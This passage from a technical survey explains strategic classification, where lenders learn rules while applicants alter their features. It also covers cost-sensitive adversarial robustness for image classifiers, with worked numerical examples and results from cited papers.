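When costs add up over separate features, an applicant changes only the feature that raises her score most per unit of cost, and this change may lower her score under w\*. Suppose w = (2, −3), w\* = (2, 1) and both features cost the same to change. Applicants then lower their second feature, although a higher value indicates that they are qualified. Shifting an unqualified applicant back would therefore move her towards the qualified side. Ahmadi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a higher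 value of every feature is better and by setting any negative weight to zero after each update. With d features, their bound is then roughly d + 1 times as large.

### Correct decisions that still reward manipulation

The strategic perceptron stops updating once its decisions are correct, even if qualified applicants still have to alter their features to get approval. Shen and colleagues also want agents to be truthful, meaning that each agent's best response is to leave its features unchanged.

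They illustrate the difference with six agents and a reach of 0.5. The qualified agents are at (−1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), and the unqualified ones are at (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The maximum-margin boundary has w = (0, 1), b = 0 and a margin of 1. The weights (1, 2) with b = 0 also separate the agents, but with a margin of only 0.447. The table gives each agent's signed distance from the two boundaries before the lender raises the threshold.

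| Agent | Qualified | Distance with w = (0, 1) | Distance with w = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 0.447 |
| (0, 1) | Yes | 1 | 0.894 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1.342 |
| (2, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1.789 |
| (−1, −1) | No | −1 | −1.342 |
| (1, −1) | No | −1 | −0.447 |

The lender raises the threshold to 0.5 in both cases. With w = (0, 1), every qualified agent is already above it and every unqualified agent is 1.5 below it, so no agent alters her features. With w = (1, 2), the agent at (−1, 1) falls short by 0.053 and alters her features to reach it. Both rules classify all six agents correctly after they respond, but all six report their true features only under the first.

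The strategic perceptron can settle on the second rule. Shen and colleagues prove by example that agents may manipulate the perceptron infinitely often. To see how, suppose that an unqualified seventh agent at (−1, −2), who is not in their paper, arrives before the other six. The perceptron starts by approving everyone, so it approves this agent by mistake and sets w = (1, 2). It then classifies all seven agents correctly and never updates again. The agent at (−1, 1) alters her features every time she applies, although the maximum-margin rule would have approved her as she was.

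### Learning the maximum-margin rule

Shen and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that looks for the largest margin instead of stopping at the first rule that makes no mistakes. It first gives every applicant the same decision, so applicants submit their true features because altering them would change nothing. This phase lasts until the lender has seen one qualified and one unqualified applicant, and the algorithm makes at most two mistakes during it. The algorithm then finds the maximum-margin boundary for all the proxies collected so far and publishes it with the threshold raised by r.

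As with the perceptron, the proxies must remain separable. With a maximum-margin boundary, applicants move in the direction from the nearest point of the unqualified group of proxies to the nearest point of the qualified group. Each group includes all weighted averages of its proxies. Any rule that separates the groups scores the second point higher than the first, so moving in that direction raises an applicant's score under w\*, and the proxies remain separable after the shift. The proof covers many norms for measuring cost besides Euclidean distance, but the norm and its dual must be strictly convex, which excludes ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

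The limit on mistakes comes from tracking the margin of the proxies. Adding a proxy can never increase this margin, and the margin never falls below γ. Each mistake adds a proxy that lies on the boundary or on the wrong side of it, before the lender raises the threshold. The boundary then has to change, and the margin falls by at least a fixed factor κ < 1. The number of mistakes after the initial phase is therefore at most

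log(D/γ) / log(1/κ),

where D is half the largest distance between any two applicants, plus r. For straight-line costs,

κ² ≤ max{1 − γ²/(4E²), 1/2},

where E is half the largest distance between two applicants of the same class, plus r.

The same argument limits manipulation. An unqualified applicant who alters her features gets approval, so the bound on mistakes already counts her. A qualified applicant who moves ends up at distance r from the unraised boundary. If γ > r, she is too close for the current margin, and the margin must fall again. The factor for such an applicant satisfies

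κ² ≤ max{1 − (γ − r)²/(4E²), (γ + r)/(2γ)}.

As γ falls towards r, this limit approaches 1 and the bound on manipulations grows without limit.

For the six agents, D is about 2.3 and E is 2, so the formulas give bounds of 25 mistakes after the initial phase and 105 manipulations. The strategic perceptron's bound for the same agents is 7 mistakes, with no limit on manipulations. The new algorithm's mistake bound can therefore be larger than the perceptron's, but Shen and colleagues show that it is larger by at most a logarithmic factor. It can also be exponentially smaller when each class is compact compared with the gap between the classes.

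If applicants arrive at random from a fixed population and γ > r, the published rule also converges with probability one to the maximum-margin rule for the true features, with its threshold raised by r. Manipulation occurs only finitely many times. After that, every new proxy equals the applicant's true features, and over time these proxies cover the whole population. The early proxies do not distort the result, because the maximum-margin rule also separates them with a margin of at least γ. Shen and colleagues do not say how fast the rule converges.

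### Cheaper algorithms and their conditions

The algorithm solves a larger problem after every applicant. For straight-line costs, Shen and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation because it takes only one gradient step per applicant. It still has to search all the past proxies for the lowest-scoring qualified one and the highest-scoring unqualified one. It then moves the weights in the direction that separates the two and publishes a weighted average of the weights so far. This version also makes finitely many mistakes and converges under the same conditions, but without explicit bounds.

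The third algorithm generalises the strategic perceptron. It learns the constant b directly, so it does not have to search for an origin. It can also use prior knowledge about the weights, for example that none is negative. The table shows the margin each version needs for its guarantees.

| Algorithm | Finitely many mistakes | Finitely many manipulations and convergence to the maximum-margin rule |
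|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin on all proxies | γ > 0 | γ > r |
| Gradient version, straight-line costs | γ > 0 | γ > r |
| Perceptron, no prior knowledge | γ > r | Not guaranteed |
| Perceptron, boundary through the origin, straight-line costs | γ > 0 | Not guaranteed |
| Perceptron, no negative weights in the maximum-margin rule | γ > 0 | Not guaranteed |

The last row covers costs based on any ℓp norm, including costs that differ by feature. Without knowledge of these costs, the perceptron needs strict conditions. For every norm except the Euclidean norm, Shen and colleagues construct data with γ ≤ r on which a perceptron without a constant term makes infinitely many mistakes with probability at least 1/3.

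The maximum-margin algorithm also loses its guarantee on manipulation when the margin is too small. In another of their examples, the reach is √2 and the margin is 1. Two qualified applicants are at (0, 1) and (−2, 1), and an unqualified one is at (−2, −1). Each new applicant is equally likely to be any of the three. With probability 1/3, the lender sees the applicants at (0, 1) and (−2, −1) before the one at (−2, 1), and learns a diagonal boundary with w proportional to (1, 1). The applicant at (−2, 1) then has to move to (−1, 2) to get approval. Her proxy at (−1, 2) fits the diagonal boundary perfectly, so the rule never changes and she manipulates it every time she applies.

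### Half the reach is enough

Shen and colleagues write that when the margin is smaller than the reach, every rule either misclassifies someone or makes someone move. This is true of the maximum-margin rule with its threshold raised by the full reach, but not of every linear rule. The algebra below is not from their paper.

As with the loan applicants earlier, when γ > r/2 the lender can raise the threshold by an amount s, where r − γ < s ≤ γ. The lower bound keeps out unqualified applicants, and the upper bound ensures that no qualified applicant has to move. Setting s = r/2 always works, so the lender does not need to know the margin precisely.

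A linear rule can classify every applicant correctly, with nobody moving, only if some linear boundary separates the two groups with a margin greater than r/2. Under such a rule, every qualified applicant is on or above the published boundary and every unqualified one is more than r below it, so a parallel boundary midway between the groups has a margin greater than r/2.

In the example with a reach of √2, the margin of 1 is less than the reach but more than half of it. A rule that approves anyone whose second feature is at least 0.9 accepts both qualified applicants as they are, while the unqualified applicant would have to move 1.9 to be approved, which is beyond the reach. In the example with six agents, raising the threshold by 0.25 instead of 0.5 leaves everyone truthful even when w = (1, 2), because the margin of 0.447 is more than half the reach. The manipulation in that example therefore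 comes from both the height of the threshold and the direction of w.

Raising the threshold by only half the reach, however, lets in some unqualified applicants if the margin is r/2 or less, whereas raising it by the full reach gives correct decisions for any positive margin. A lender that is still learning cannot easily tell which case it is in, because the margin of the proxies it has collected is never smaller than the true margin and may be much larger. The proofs for the three algorithms also use the full increase, so they do not show that a lender could learn safely with half of it.

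### Tests on lending data

Shen and colleagues compared the three algorithms on data from a lending platform and on synthetic data. They counted mistakes and manipulations and measured how far each learned rule was from the maximum-margin rule for unaltered features. The maximum-margin algorithm generally did best on all three measures and made far fewer mistakes than the perceptron on both kinds of data. The gradient version also often did better than the perceptron.

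The advantage in mistakes is notable because the theory does not guarantee it, since the perceptron can have the smaller bound, as with the six agents. The results on manipulation are less surprising, because only the two margin-based algorithms continue to adjust the rule when all its decisions are correct. The borrowers on the platform never saw the rules in the experiment, so their responses had to come from the model. The comparison therefore does not show how real borrowers would react to a rule that changes after each application.

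All three algorithms also need a label showing whether each applicant was qualified, including those the lender rejects. In practice, a lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Once the perceptron that switched between a threshold of 1 and rejecting everyone had rejected everyone, it would receive no labels with which to correct that rule, and it would stop lending. *Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback* (Zhao, Mao and Liang, 2025) studies this harder problem, in which the lender sees every applicant's submitted features but learns the labels only of those it approves. The labels can also be noisy.

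## Unknown costs and curved boundaries

A lender that raises its threshold by the reach needs only a positive margin, as long as it knows the reach and a straight boundary separates qualified from unqualified applicants. If either condition fails, the size of the margin matters again.

### The margin as a tolerance for error about the reach

The condition s − γ ≤ r < s + γ from the section on loan applicants gives the thresholds s that work for a known reach r, and also the reaches for which a fixed threshold works. A lender that sets s to the reach it assumes will classify everyone correctly if the true reach is no more than γ below the assumed one and less than γ above it. For the four points at −3, −1, 1 and 3, with s = 2, the true reach can be anything from 1 up to, but not including, 3. With a reach of 0.9 the qualified applicant at 1 cannot get to the threshold, and with a reach of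 3 the unqualified applicant at −1 can. If a loan is worth 2, the reaches that work correspond to costs per unit above 2/3 and no higher than 2. A lender that assumes a cost of 1 therefore makes no mistakes if the true cost is twice as high, but it wrongly accepts the applicant at −1 if the true cost is a third lower.

Applicants may also differ in reach. The threshold must be greater than the longest reach among unqualified applicants minus γ, and at most the shortest reach among qualified applicants plus γ. Such a threshold exists if the longest unqualified reach exceeds the shortest qualified reach by less than 2γ. For example, if the margin is 1, unqualified applicants can move up to 3, and all qualified applicants can move at least 1.5, then any threshold above 2 and up to 2.5 works. If qualified applicants never alter their features, their reach is zero and the condition becomes γ >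 r/2, as before.

The tolerance limits error in both directions, so a lender cannot protect itself just by assuming a long reach. A classifier that withstands an adversary with reach 4 also withstands one with reach 2. But if the lender sets s = 4 and the true reach is 2, the qualified applicant at 1 would have to move 3 to get the loan, and cannot. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld explain more generally that movement by qualified people corrects mistakes the lender would otherwise make, so a rule that overestimates movement relies on corrections that never happen.

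### How much harm a small error can do

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study a lender that must commit to one linear rule before seeing how people respond. They prove that any error in the assumed relative costs of changing features, however small, can lead to a high error rate. For any two different cost matrices and any ε up to one half, they construct a population for which each matrix has a perfect rule. Every rule that is perfect under the first matrix has an error rate of ε under the second, and every rule that is perfect under the second has an error rate of 1 − ε under the first.

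The construction depends on a small margin. It puts the qualified people, a share ε of the population, on one plane and the unqualified people on a parallel plane, with a gap between the planes smaller than the difference between the two reaches. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the lender assumes a reach of 2. Its threshold must then be above 1.9 and no higher than 2.1. If the true reach is 1.7, all the qualified people fall short, and if it is 2.3, all the unqualified people get in. The theorem does not contradict the tolerance above, because it lets the population depend on the lender's error. For a population with a fixed margin, an error in the reach smaller than that margin is harmless.

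Real populations rarely have a clear gap, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also analyse two equally common classes with overlapping normal distributions. If each class mean is a distance m from the ordinary boundary, the standard deviation is σ and the lender misjudges the reach by e, the error rate rises by

Φ(m/σ) − ½[Φ((m − e)/σ) + Φ((m + e)/σ)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 1 and σ = 0.5, the error rate is 2.3% when the lender knows the reach. It is 3.7% when the lender is wrong by 0.25, 8.0% when it is wrong by 0.5, and 25% when it is wrong by 1. Small errors about the reach therefore do little damage here.

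However, a small error in the cost can cause a large error in the reach, because reach is the gain divided by the cost. With a gain of 2, mistaking a cost of 2 for 2.1 changes the reach by about 0.05, but mistaking a cost of 0.1 for 0.2 changes it by 10. A lender therefore most needs to know the costs of the features that are easiest to change. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's numerical illustrations, the extra error rose rapidly towards one half as the number of features grew.

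### Planning for a range of costs

Their remedy is to choose a set C of plausible costs and minimise the worst loss over the whole set. Let K be the largest increase in score that a given cost allows, which is r‖w‖ for straight-line costs. The lender solves

minimise over w and b: max over costs in C of [average of max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b + K)} + λK].

The average is the strategic hinge loss, and the penalty λK makes the problem convex, as before. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty could do the same, but its coefficient would have to grow as the easiest feature to manipulate became easier to manipulate.

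The algorithm alternates between finding the cost in C that is worst for the current rule and adjusting the rule to lower the loss under that cost. The first step is fast because costs affect the loss only through the number K. As K rises, the losses of qualified people fall until they reach zero, while those of unqualified people stay at zero and then rise. The total loss is therefore a series of straight segments, and the algorithm checks each point where the slope changes. Comparing only the smallest and largest K would be enough, since the slope never decreases.

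Suppose the reach on the four points could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5. The rule with w = 2 and b = −4, which puts the threshold at 2, has zero strategic hinge loss throughout this range. If the reach were known to be 2, w = 1 and b = −2 would be enough. The larger weight is needed because the uncertainty halves the margin. In general, if the reach may be up to h above or below the lender's estimate, a margin of γ shrinks to γ − h, as it would against an adversary with reach h.

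After T steps on n training examples, with high probability, the rule's worst error rate over C is at most the lowest worst-case strategic hinge loss that any rule can achieve, plus terms that shrink in proportion to 1/√T and 1/√n. A second algorithm uses small batches of data and converges at almost the same rate. The guarantee is weak if the range of costs is too wide for the margin, because the lowest achievable loss is then large. The work is entirely theoretical. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld leave open what happens when the true cost lies outside C, but they conjecture that the guarantee would weaken gradually.

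### Learning the reach from applications

A lender or university that makes decisions every year can learn from how people respond. Lechner, Urner and Ben-David (2023), in *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations*, consider a university that has records of past students' true features and results. Each year it publishes an admission rule and receives altered applications, but it will not know for years who graduates. The online algorithms in the previous section need a label for every applicant, but this university has labels only for its past students.

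Lechner and colleagues count an error when a rule mislabels someone's true features, or when it rejects those features but the person could alter them to be accepted. A rule that makes qualified people alter their features is therefore in error. When some threshold on a single feature has no errors of either kind, one round of learning is enough. The university publishes the highest threshold that accepts every qualified person in its sample on their true features. For the four points, this threshold is 1. It makes no errors for any reach below 2, so the university doesn't need to learn the reach.

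When no threshold is perfect, the university lists candidate reaches, each the longest it could guard against for a given small increase in the error rate. It publishes the best threshold for the middle candidate and compares the next applications with what each candidate predicts. It discards the shorter reaches if people move further than the middle candidate predicts, and the longer ones otherwise. Each round halves the list, so 20 candidates take about five rounds.

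The method extends to many other kinds of rule if the possible patterns of manipulation can be ordered from least to most extensive. Uncertainty about how much applicants value admission meets this condition, but uncertainty about which features are easy to change generally does not.

### Applicants who do not know the rule

Many lenders keep their rules secret, so applicants have to guess them from the decisions they observe. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study a lender that keeps its rule secret but raises its threshold as if applicants knew the rule. Their "price of opacity" is the lender's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it.

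Suppose the threshold and the reach are both 2. If applicants guess that the threshold is 1.9, the qualified applicant at 1 moves to 1.9 and does not get the loan. Everyone else whose true features lie between 0 and 2 is also rejected. Any underestimate, however small, has the same effect. If applicants guess 2.1, those who move go slightly farther than they need to and still get the loan. Only those between 0 and 0.1 lose out, because they wrongly believe the threshold is beyond their reach.

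In Ghalme and colleagues' model, secrecy changes results only by rejecting people whom a published rule would have accepted. Each rejection adds an error if the person is qualified and removes one of the published rule's errors if not. Secrecy cannot remove more errors than the published rule makes, so it makes the lender less accurate whenever the share of the population it affects is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

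If γ > r/2, the lender can protect against this by using the lower threshold from the previous section, which qualified applicants already meet and unqualified ones cannot reach. Wrong guesses about the threshold then do no harm if there is only one feature, but they still can if there are several, because an applicant may change the wrong feature and lower her own score.

Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect on simulated people with one normally distributed feature, half of them qualified. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when each person had seen only a few decisions. It levelled off at about 30 points after roughly 100 decisions, even though people's estimates of the rule were very accurate by then. It stayed that high because about 48% of this population had to change their feature to be accepted, and anyone who stopped just short was rejected.

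They also used 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper, with the platform's own risk ratings as labels and simulated changes to the applications. Hiding the rule from applicants raised the error rate by about 9 points when they had seen few decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Using the platform's social network, they also simulated what applicants would learn from their contacts. One woman would have got a loan with her true features, but all except one of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was refused.

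Secrecy can also hurt the decision-maker when the rule keeps changing. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers agents who respond to a weighted average of past rules because they cannot see the current one. Hiding the rule can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor that grows as agents give more weight to older rules.

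### When the boundary is curved

The accepted region is the set of applications that the published rule accepts. People end up approved if their true features lie in this region or within reach of it. With a straight boundary, the region of true features that lead to approval is the accepted region shifted outward by r, which is why raising the threshold works.

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) show in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* that this correction can fail when the boundary is curved. Suppose there are two features, the reach is 2 and the qualified people occupy a disc of radius 3. The lender can accept only the points within 1 of the disc's centre, and this region grows to radius 3 after people respond. But if the qualified people occupy a disc of radius 1, no rule produces that disc as its final region, because accepting even a single point lets in everyone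 within 2 of it.

Corners also cause errors. If the qualified people fill a square with sides of 6, the lender can accept a central square with sides of 2. After people move, the lender accepts everyone who started inside the large square with its corners rounded off, which leaves out about 9.5% of the square's area. Accepting a larger region would let in people from outside the large square.

For a smooth boundary, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld describe the change in terms of curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary at a point. It is positive where the boundary bends around the accepted region, as on a disc, and negative where it bends around a rejected one. Unless another part of the accepted region is closer, the curvature after people respond is

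κ/(1 + rκ).

The radius of the curve therefore grows by r around an accepted region, so the final curvature there cannot exceed 1/r. The radius shrinks by r around a rejected region. With a reach of r = 2, a rejected disc of radius 3 shrinks to radius 1, and one of radius 1.5 disappears. Accepted regions that were separate can merge, and a rejected region with a narrow middle can split in two.

Neural networks and some other methods are called universal approximators because they can approximate any reasonable boundary. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conclude that they lose this property when people respond strategically, because no published rule can produce certain final regions. In one of their examples, qualified and unqualified people alternate at whole numbers on a line. A flexible enough rule would classify all of them correctly if nobody moved. With a reach of 2, no rule can be more than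 70% accurate, and this limit falls towards 50% as the reach grows.

A large enough margin removes the problem, by an argument that is not from their paper. Suppose that every qualified person is at least 2γ from every unqualified one, as when a boundary with margin γ separates them. If γ > r/2, the lender can accept exactly the features of the qualified people, and no unqualified person can reach any of them. Some populations need this much margin. If 2γ ≤ r and a qualified person has unqualified people at distance 2γ on both sides along a line, every point she can reach is also within reach of one of them. So with curved boundaries, a positive margin may not be enough even if the lender knows the reach exactly, but a margin of more than half the reach always is. This shows only that a suitable rule exists, and the lender may need a lot of data to find it.

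Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld also calculated the highest accuracy any rule could achieve on small artificial data sets with two features and 25 people in each class. When the classes overlapped heavily, this limit was well below 100% and fell as the reach grew. But it was much higher than the best linear rule's accuracy, so a lender facing strategic applicants can still gain from a curved boundary.

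### Learning curved rules

Strategic behaviour can make a family of rules simpler or more complex. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. A family whose rules reject only small, separate discs can have an infinite VC dimension. If every disc is small enough for the people inside to move out, all the rules end up accepting everyone and the dimension falls to zero. Conversely, small accepted discs can grow until they overlap, which raises the dimension. For polynomials and most neural networks, a finite dimension cannot fall.

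They conjecture that any learnable family remains learnable when the cost of moving is a norm. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, prove a similar result, but Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld point out that it depends on each person having a finite number of possible moves.

A more practical difficulty is predicting how people will respond. The distance formula gives the best response to a linear rule, but a curved rule requires a search for the nearest accepted point. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) treats this search as a constrained optimisation problem and solves it through its dual. The method reproduces the known responses to linear rules and also works for non-linear ones. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) uses a similar formulation to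 train classifiers, and reports higher accuracy on common data sets after people respond. As with attacks on image classifiers, a search that misses the nearest accepted point would make a rule look harder to manipulate than it is.

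## Image classifiers facing opponents with particular goals

With two classes, an opponent has only one wrong label to aim for, but an image classifier may have ten or a hundred classes, and someone who alters an image may care about only a few of the possible errors. A cheque forger, for example, wants a bank's machine to read a 1 as a 9, but not a 9 as a 1. Adversarial training protects against both errors, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, argue that such broad protection makes classifiers more conservative than they need to be. They propose training against opponents who pursue their own goals, using whatever the defender knows or believes about those goals.

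### Utility tables and strategic training

A table u describes what an opponent wants. The entry u(y, k) is the opponent's gain when the classifier predicts class k for an image whose true class is y. The opponent can move the image by at most its reach r and picks the move that leads to the most valuable prediction:

δᵤ = the δ that maximises u(y, f(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

The table below shows how five opponents might value the possible predictions for an image of a cat, if the other classes are dogs, trucks and ships.

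| Opponent | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Semantic (wants a wrong class of the same kind) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-semantic (wants a class of another kind) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Zero utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A loan applicant fits the same scheme. Her table has a 1 for approval and a 0 for rejection, whatever her true class.

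The defender usually does not know the exact table, so Ehrenberg and colleagues let it specify a set U of tables that it considers plausible, which they call an incentive uncertainty set. Strategic training looks for the classifier that does best against the worst opponent in this set:

minimise over f: max over u in U of [average loss of f on the altered images x + δᵤ].

If U contains every possible table, it contains the adversary's. The adversary accepts any wrong label it can get, so no other opponent with the same reach can cause more errors. The adversary is therefore the worst case, and strategic training becomes adversarial training. If U contains only the zero table, the opponent gains nothing by altering an image and leaves it alone, so strategic training becomes ordinary training. Between these extremes, removing a table from U either lowers the worst-case loss or leaves it unchanged.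 The defender can therefore gain by ruling out opponents, provided that it rules them out correctly.

### The cost of assuming the worst

Ehrenberg and colleagues measured how much adversarial training reduces accuracy when the real opponent is less hostile than the training assumes. For the image network ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 93.1% with ordinary training and 79.8% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was 45.5% accurate against an adversary and averaged 69.9% against opponents with one target for each true class.

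An opponent with one target per class is weaker than an adversary because it cannot choose the easiest error for each image. If it wants cats classified as ships, it has to push every cat towards "ship", including the ones that look most like dogs. The adversarially trained network still misclassified 30% of images against these opponents, but its error rate on unaltered images was already 20%. A defender who knew that it faced such an opponent would therefore be accepting errors in exchange for a lot of protection that it did not need.

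### Semantic and anti-semantic opponents

The semantic and anti-semantic opponents represent cases where the defender knows only roughly what the opponent wants. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. A semantic opponent wants the classifier to mistake one kind of animal for another or one kind of vehicle for another, while an anti-semantic opponent wants it to mistake animals for vehicles and vehicles for animals.

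The adversarially trained ResNet18 was 67.4% accurate against the anti-semantic opponent. Strategic training for that opponent raised accuracy to 73.4% and required no knowledge of which animal or vehicle the opponent preferred.

The gains in clean accuracy are less consistent. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, strategic training for a semantic opponent seemed to give ResNet18 higher clean accuracy than adversarial training did. But in an appendix to *Adversaries With Incentives*, the gain disappears when both methods use the same batch size, the number of images in each training step. Some results on CIFAR-100 are also odd, because accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images. This may be because the network trains on altered images, and an opponent with a narrow goal alters them predictably.

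Ehrenberg and colleagues conclude that even mild knowledge of the opponent's incentives can help, and that the size of the gain depends on how those incentives relate to the structure of the task.

### Distance towards particular classes

Measuring a separate distance for each wrong class suggests why the structure of the task matters, though this interpretation is not from their paper. Let d_k(x) be the length of the shortest move from an image x that makes the classifier predict class k. The ordinary margin of a correctly classified image is the smallest d_k(x) over all wrong classes. An opponent that wants only the classes in a set T can succeed only if its reach is at least the smallest d_k(x) for k in T. That distance is never shorter than the ordinary margin and can be much longer. Against such an opponent, the classifier needs a large distance only to the classes in T.

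Suppose an image has a single feature, with cats at 0, dogs at 1 and trucks at 6, and every opponent has a reach of 2. The first rule in the table predicts "cat" below 0.5, "dog" from 0.5 to 3.5 and "truck" above 3.5. The second predicts "cat" below 3.5 and "truck" above, and never predicts "dog". The table gives the number of classes, out of three, that each rule gets right.

| Rule | Nobody alters images | Anti-semantic | Semantic | Adversary |
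|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog and truck | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and truck only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Cats and dogs are too close together to protect from each other. If the classifier labels the point at 1 "dog", an opponent can move a cat there. A defender who fears an adversary therefore does best to give up on one of the two classes, which lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. The short distance between cats and dogs does not matter against an anti-semantic opponent. Both classes are at least 2.5 from the trucks' region, and the first rule makes no errors. Knowing that the opponent is semantic does not help the defender, because this opponent wants cats and dogs to be confused, and those errors are the hardest to prevent.

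The distances between real classes are also unequal, although the classes do not lie on a line. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) trained a network on handwritten digits to resist changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. For each pair of digits, they calculated how often they could prove that no such change would make the network mistake the first for the second. The proof failed for 10% of 9s when the target was 4, but for only 0.26% of 1s when the target was 9. The network was generally most vulnerable to confusing digits that look alike.

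A similar asymmetry appears with two classes when people respond strategically to a neural network. Geary and colleagues trained networks on a round cluster of positives with negatives on one side, across a narrow gap. An ordinarily trained network was easy to game. The most robust of the three networks they compared placed its boundary furthest from the negatives, because only negatives could wrongly gain a positive label by crossing it.

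### Certificates for chosen errors

Randomised smoothing can turn the distance towards particular classes into a guarantee. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, start from the standard certified radius, which for several classes is

(σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, p₁ is the probability of the correct label and p₂ that of the most common wrong one. If only some errors matter, they replace p₂ with the probability of the most common label among those errors. They prove that the new radius is at least as large as the standard one.

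Suppose that, with σ = 0.5, a network labels noisy copies of a cat picture "cat" 70% of the time, "dog" 28% and "truck" 2%. The standard radius, within which no attack can change the label from "cat", is about 0.28. The radius within which no attack can change it to "truck" is about 0.64. The network is the same in both cases, and the second radius is larger only because it excludes one wrong label instead of all of them.

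Training can enlarge these radii further. Xin and colleagues add a hinge-type loss that penalises images whose certified radius is below a target, with a separate target for the errors that matter. On CIFAR-10, they measured the share of images in the protected classes with a certified radius above 0.5 towards the chosen errors. When one particular error mattered, the share was 92.4%, compared with 58.0% for the best method designed for general robustness. Overall accuracy was about the same. When any error on images of one class mattered, the share was 54.8%, compared with 27.3%. But an existing method that gave more weight to that class's images reached 53.5%, so the loss based on certified radii added little in that case.

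Zhang and Evans had used a different kind of certificate for the same purpose. For every image and every wrong class k, they computed a lower bound J_k on the gap between the correct class's score and the score of class k, over all the perturbations allowed. If J_k is positive, no attack within the limit can produce the label k. They then added to the ordinary training loss a penalty that grows with

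log(1 + Σ C(y, k) exp(−J_k)),

where C(y, k) is the cost of mistaking class y for class k. An error with zero cost drops out of the sum, and the network is free to place its boundary close to the image on that side. The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassified without an attack, and the share of images in the relevant classes for which the chosen errors could not be ruled out. The perturbation limits were 0.2 per pixel for digits and 2/255 for photographs.

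| Errors that matter | Misclassified, general training | Misclassified, chosen errors | Not ruled out, general training | Not ruled out, chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 3.4% | 3.0% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 0 read as any other digit | 3.4% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Any odd digit misread | 3.4% | 3.3% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Animal labelled as a vehicle | 31.8% | 26.7% | 16.7% | 7.4% |
| Vehicle labelled as an animal | 31.8% | 27.6% | 12.1% | 8.0% |
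| Dog labelled as anything else | 31.8% | 30.7% | 57.2% | 28.9% |

The improvement was generally largest when few errors mattered, which fits the idea that the network needs a margin in fewer directions. The gains in accuracy on unaltered photographs are harder to interpret, because the general method minimised only a certified loss, while the new one also included the ordinary loss, with a constant tuned for each task to balance the two. Some of the gain may come from that change rather than from ignoring unimportant errors. On digits, the networks were already accurate, and for several tasks the new method made slightly more mistakes on unaltered images than the general one.

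Zhang and Evans also modelled the cheque forger directly. They assigned a cost only to changes from a smaller digit to a larger one. The cost was the square of the difference, so turning a 1 into a 9 cost 64 and turning a 4 into a 5 cost 1. The average cost of the changes they could not rule out fell from 2.25 to 0.95, while the error on unaltered digits rose from 3.39% to 3.47%.

### Harm to the defender and gain to the opponent

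A cost matrix records how much each error harms the defender, whereas a utility table, which looks similar, records how much the opponent gains. Xin and colleagues apply their method to photographs of skin lesions and treat a malignant lesion labelled benign as ten times as bad as the reverse. That error is worth preventing even if nobody wants to cause it. Their method certified 34.4% of the images that mattered, against 21.1% for the best general method. It also detected more of the malignant lesions in the first place, although it missed almost three in five of them.

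With a cost matrix, the defender decides, based on their own priorities, not to count certain errors, even if an attacker can cause them. In strategic training, the defender counts every error but predicts that the opponent won't cause some of them, and that prediction can be wrong.

### Misjudged incentives

When Ehrenberg and colleagues tested the network trained for an anti-semantic opponent against a full adversary, it was only 33.4% accurate, compared with 45.5% for the adversarially trained network. Relative to adversarial training, strategic training therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points when the prediction about the opponent was wrong and raised it by 6 when the prediction was right. If the opponent must be one of these two types, strategic training gives the higher expected accuracy as long as the chance of a full adversary is below about one in three. A defender for whom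 a successful attack would be disastrous might reasonably require a much lower chance before choosing strategic training.

The worst mistake in training is to leave out exactly the errors that the opponent wants. Ehrenberg and colleagues also consider an opponent who knows which targets the network was not trained to defend. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how exposed those targets are. The full adversary caused errors on 66.6% of images, and the anti-semantic opponent on 26.6%. Every wrong class in CIFAR-10 is either of the same kind as the true class or of the other kind, so if the simulated attacks found every possible error, a semantic opponent could cause errors on at least 40% of images.

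A defender has less room for error about opponents' incentives than about their reach. A lender that misjudges the reach by less than the margin makes no mistakes. But strategic training sets no minimum distance to a class that no opponent in U wants, so an unexpected opponent may need only a small reach.

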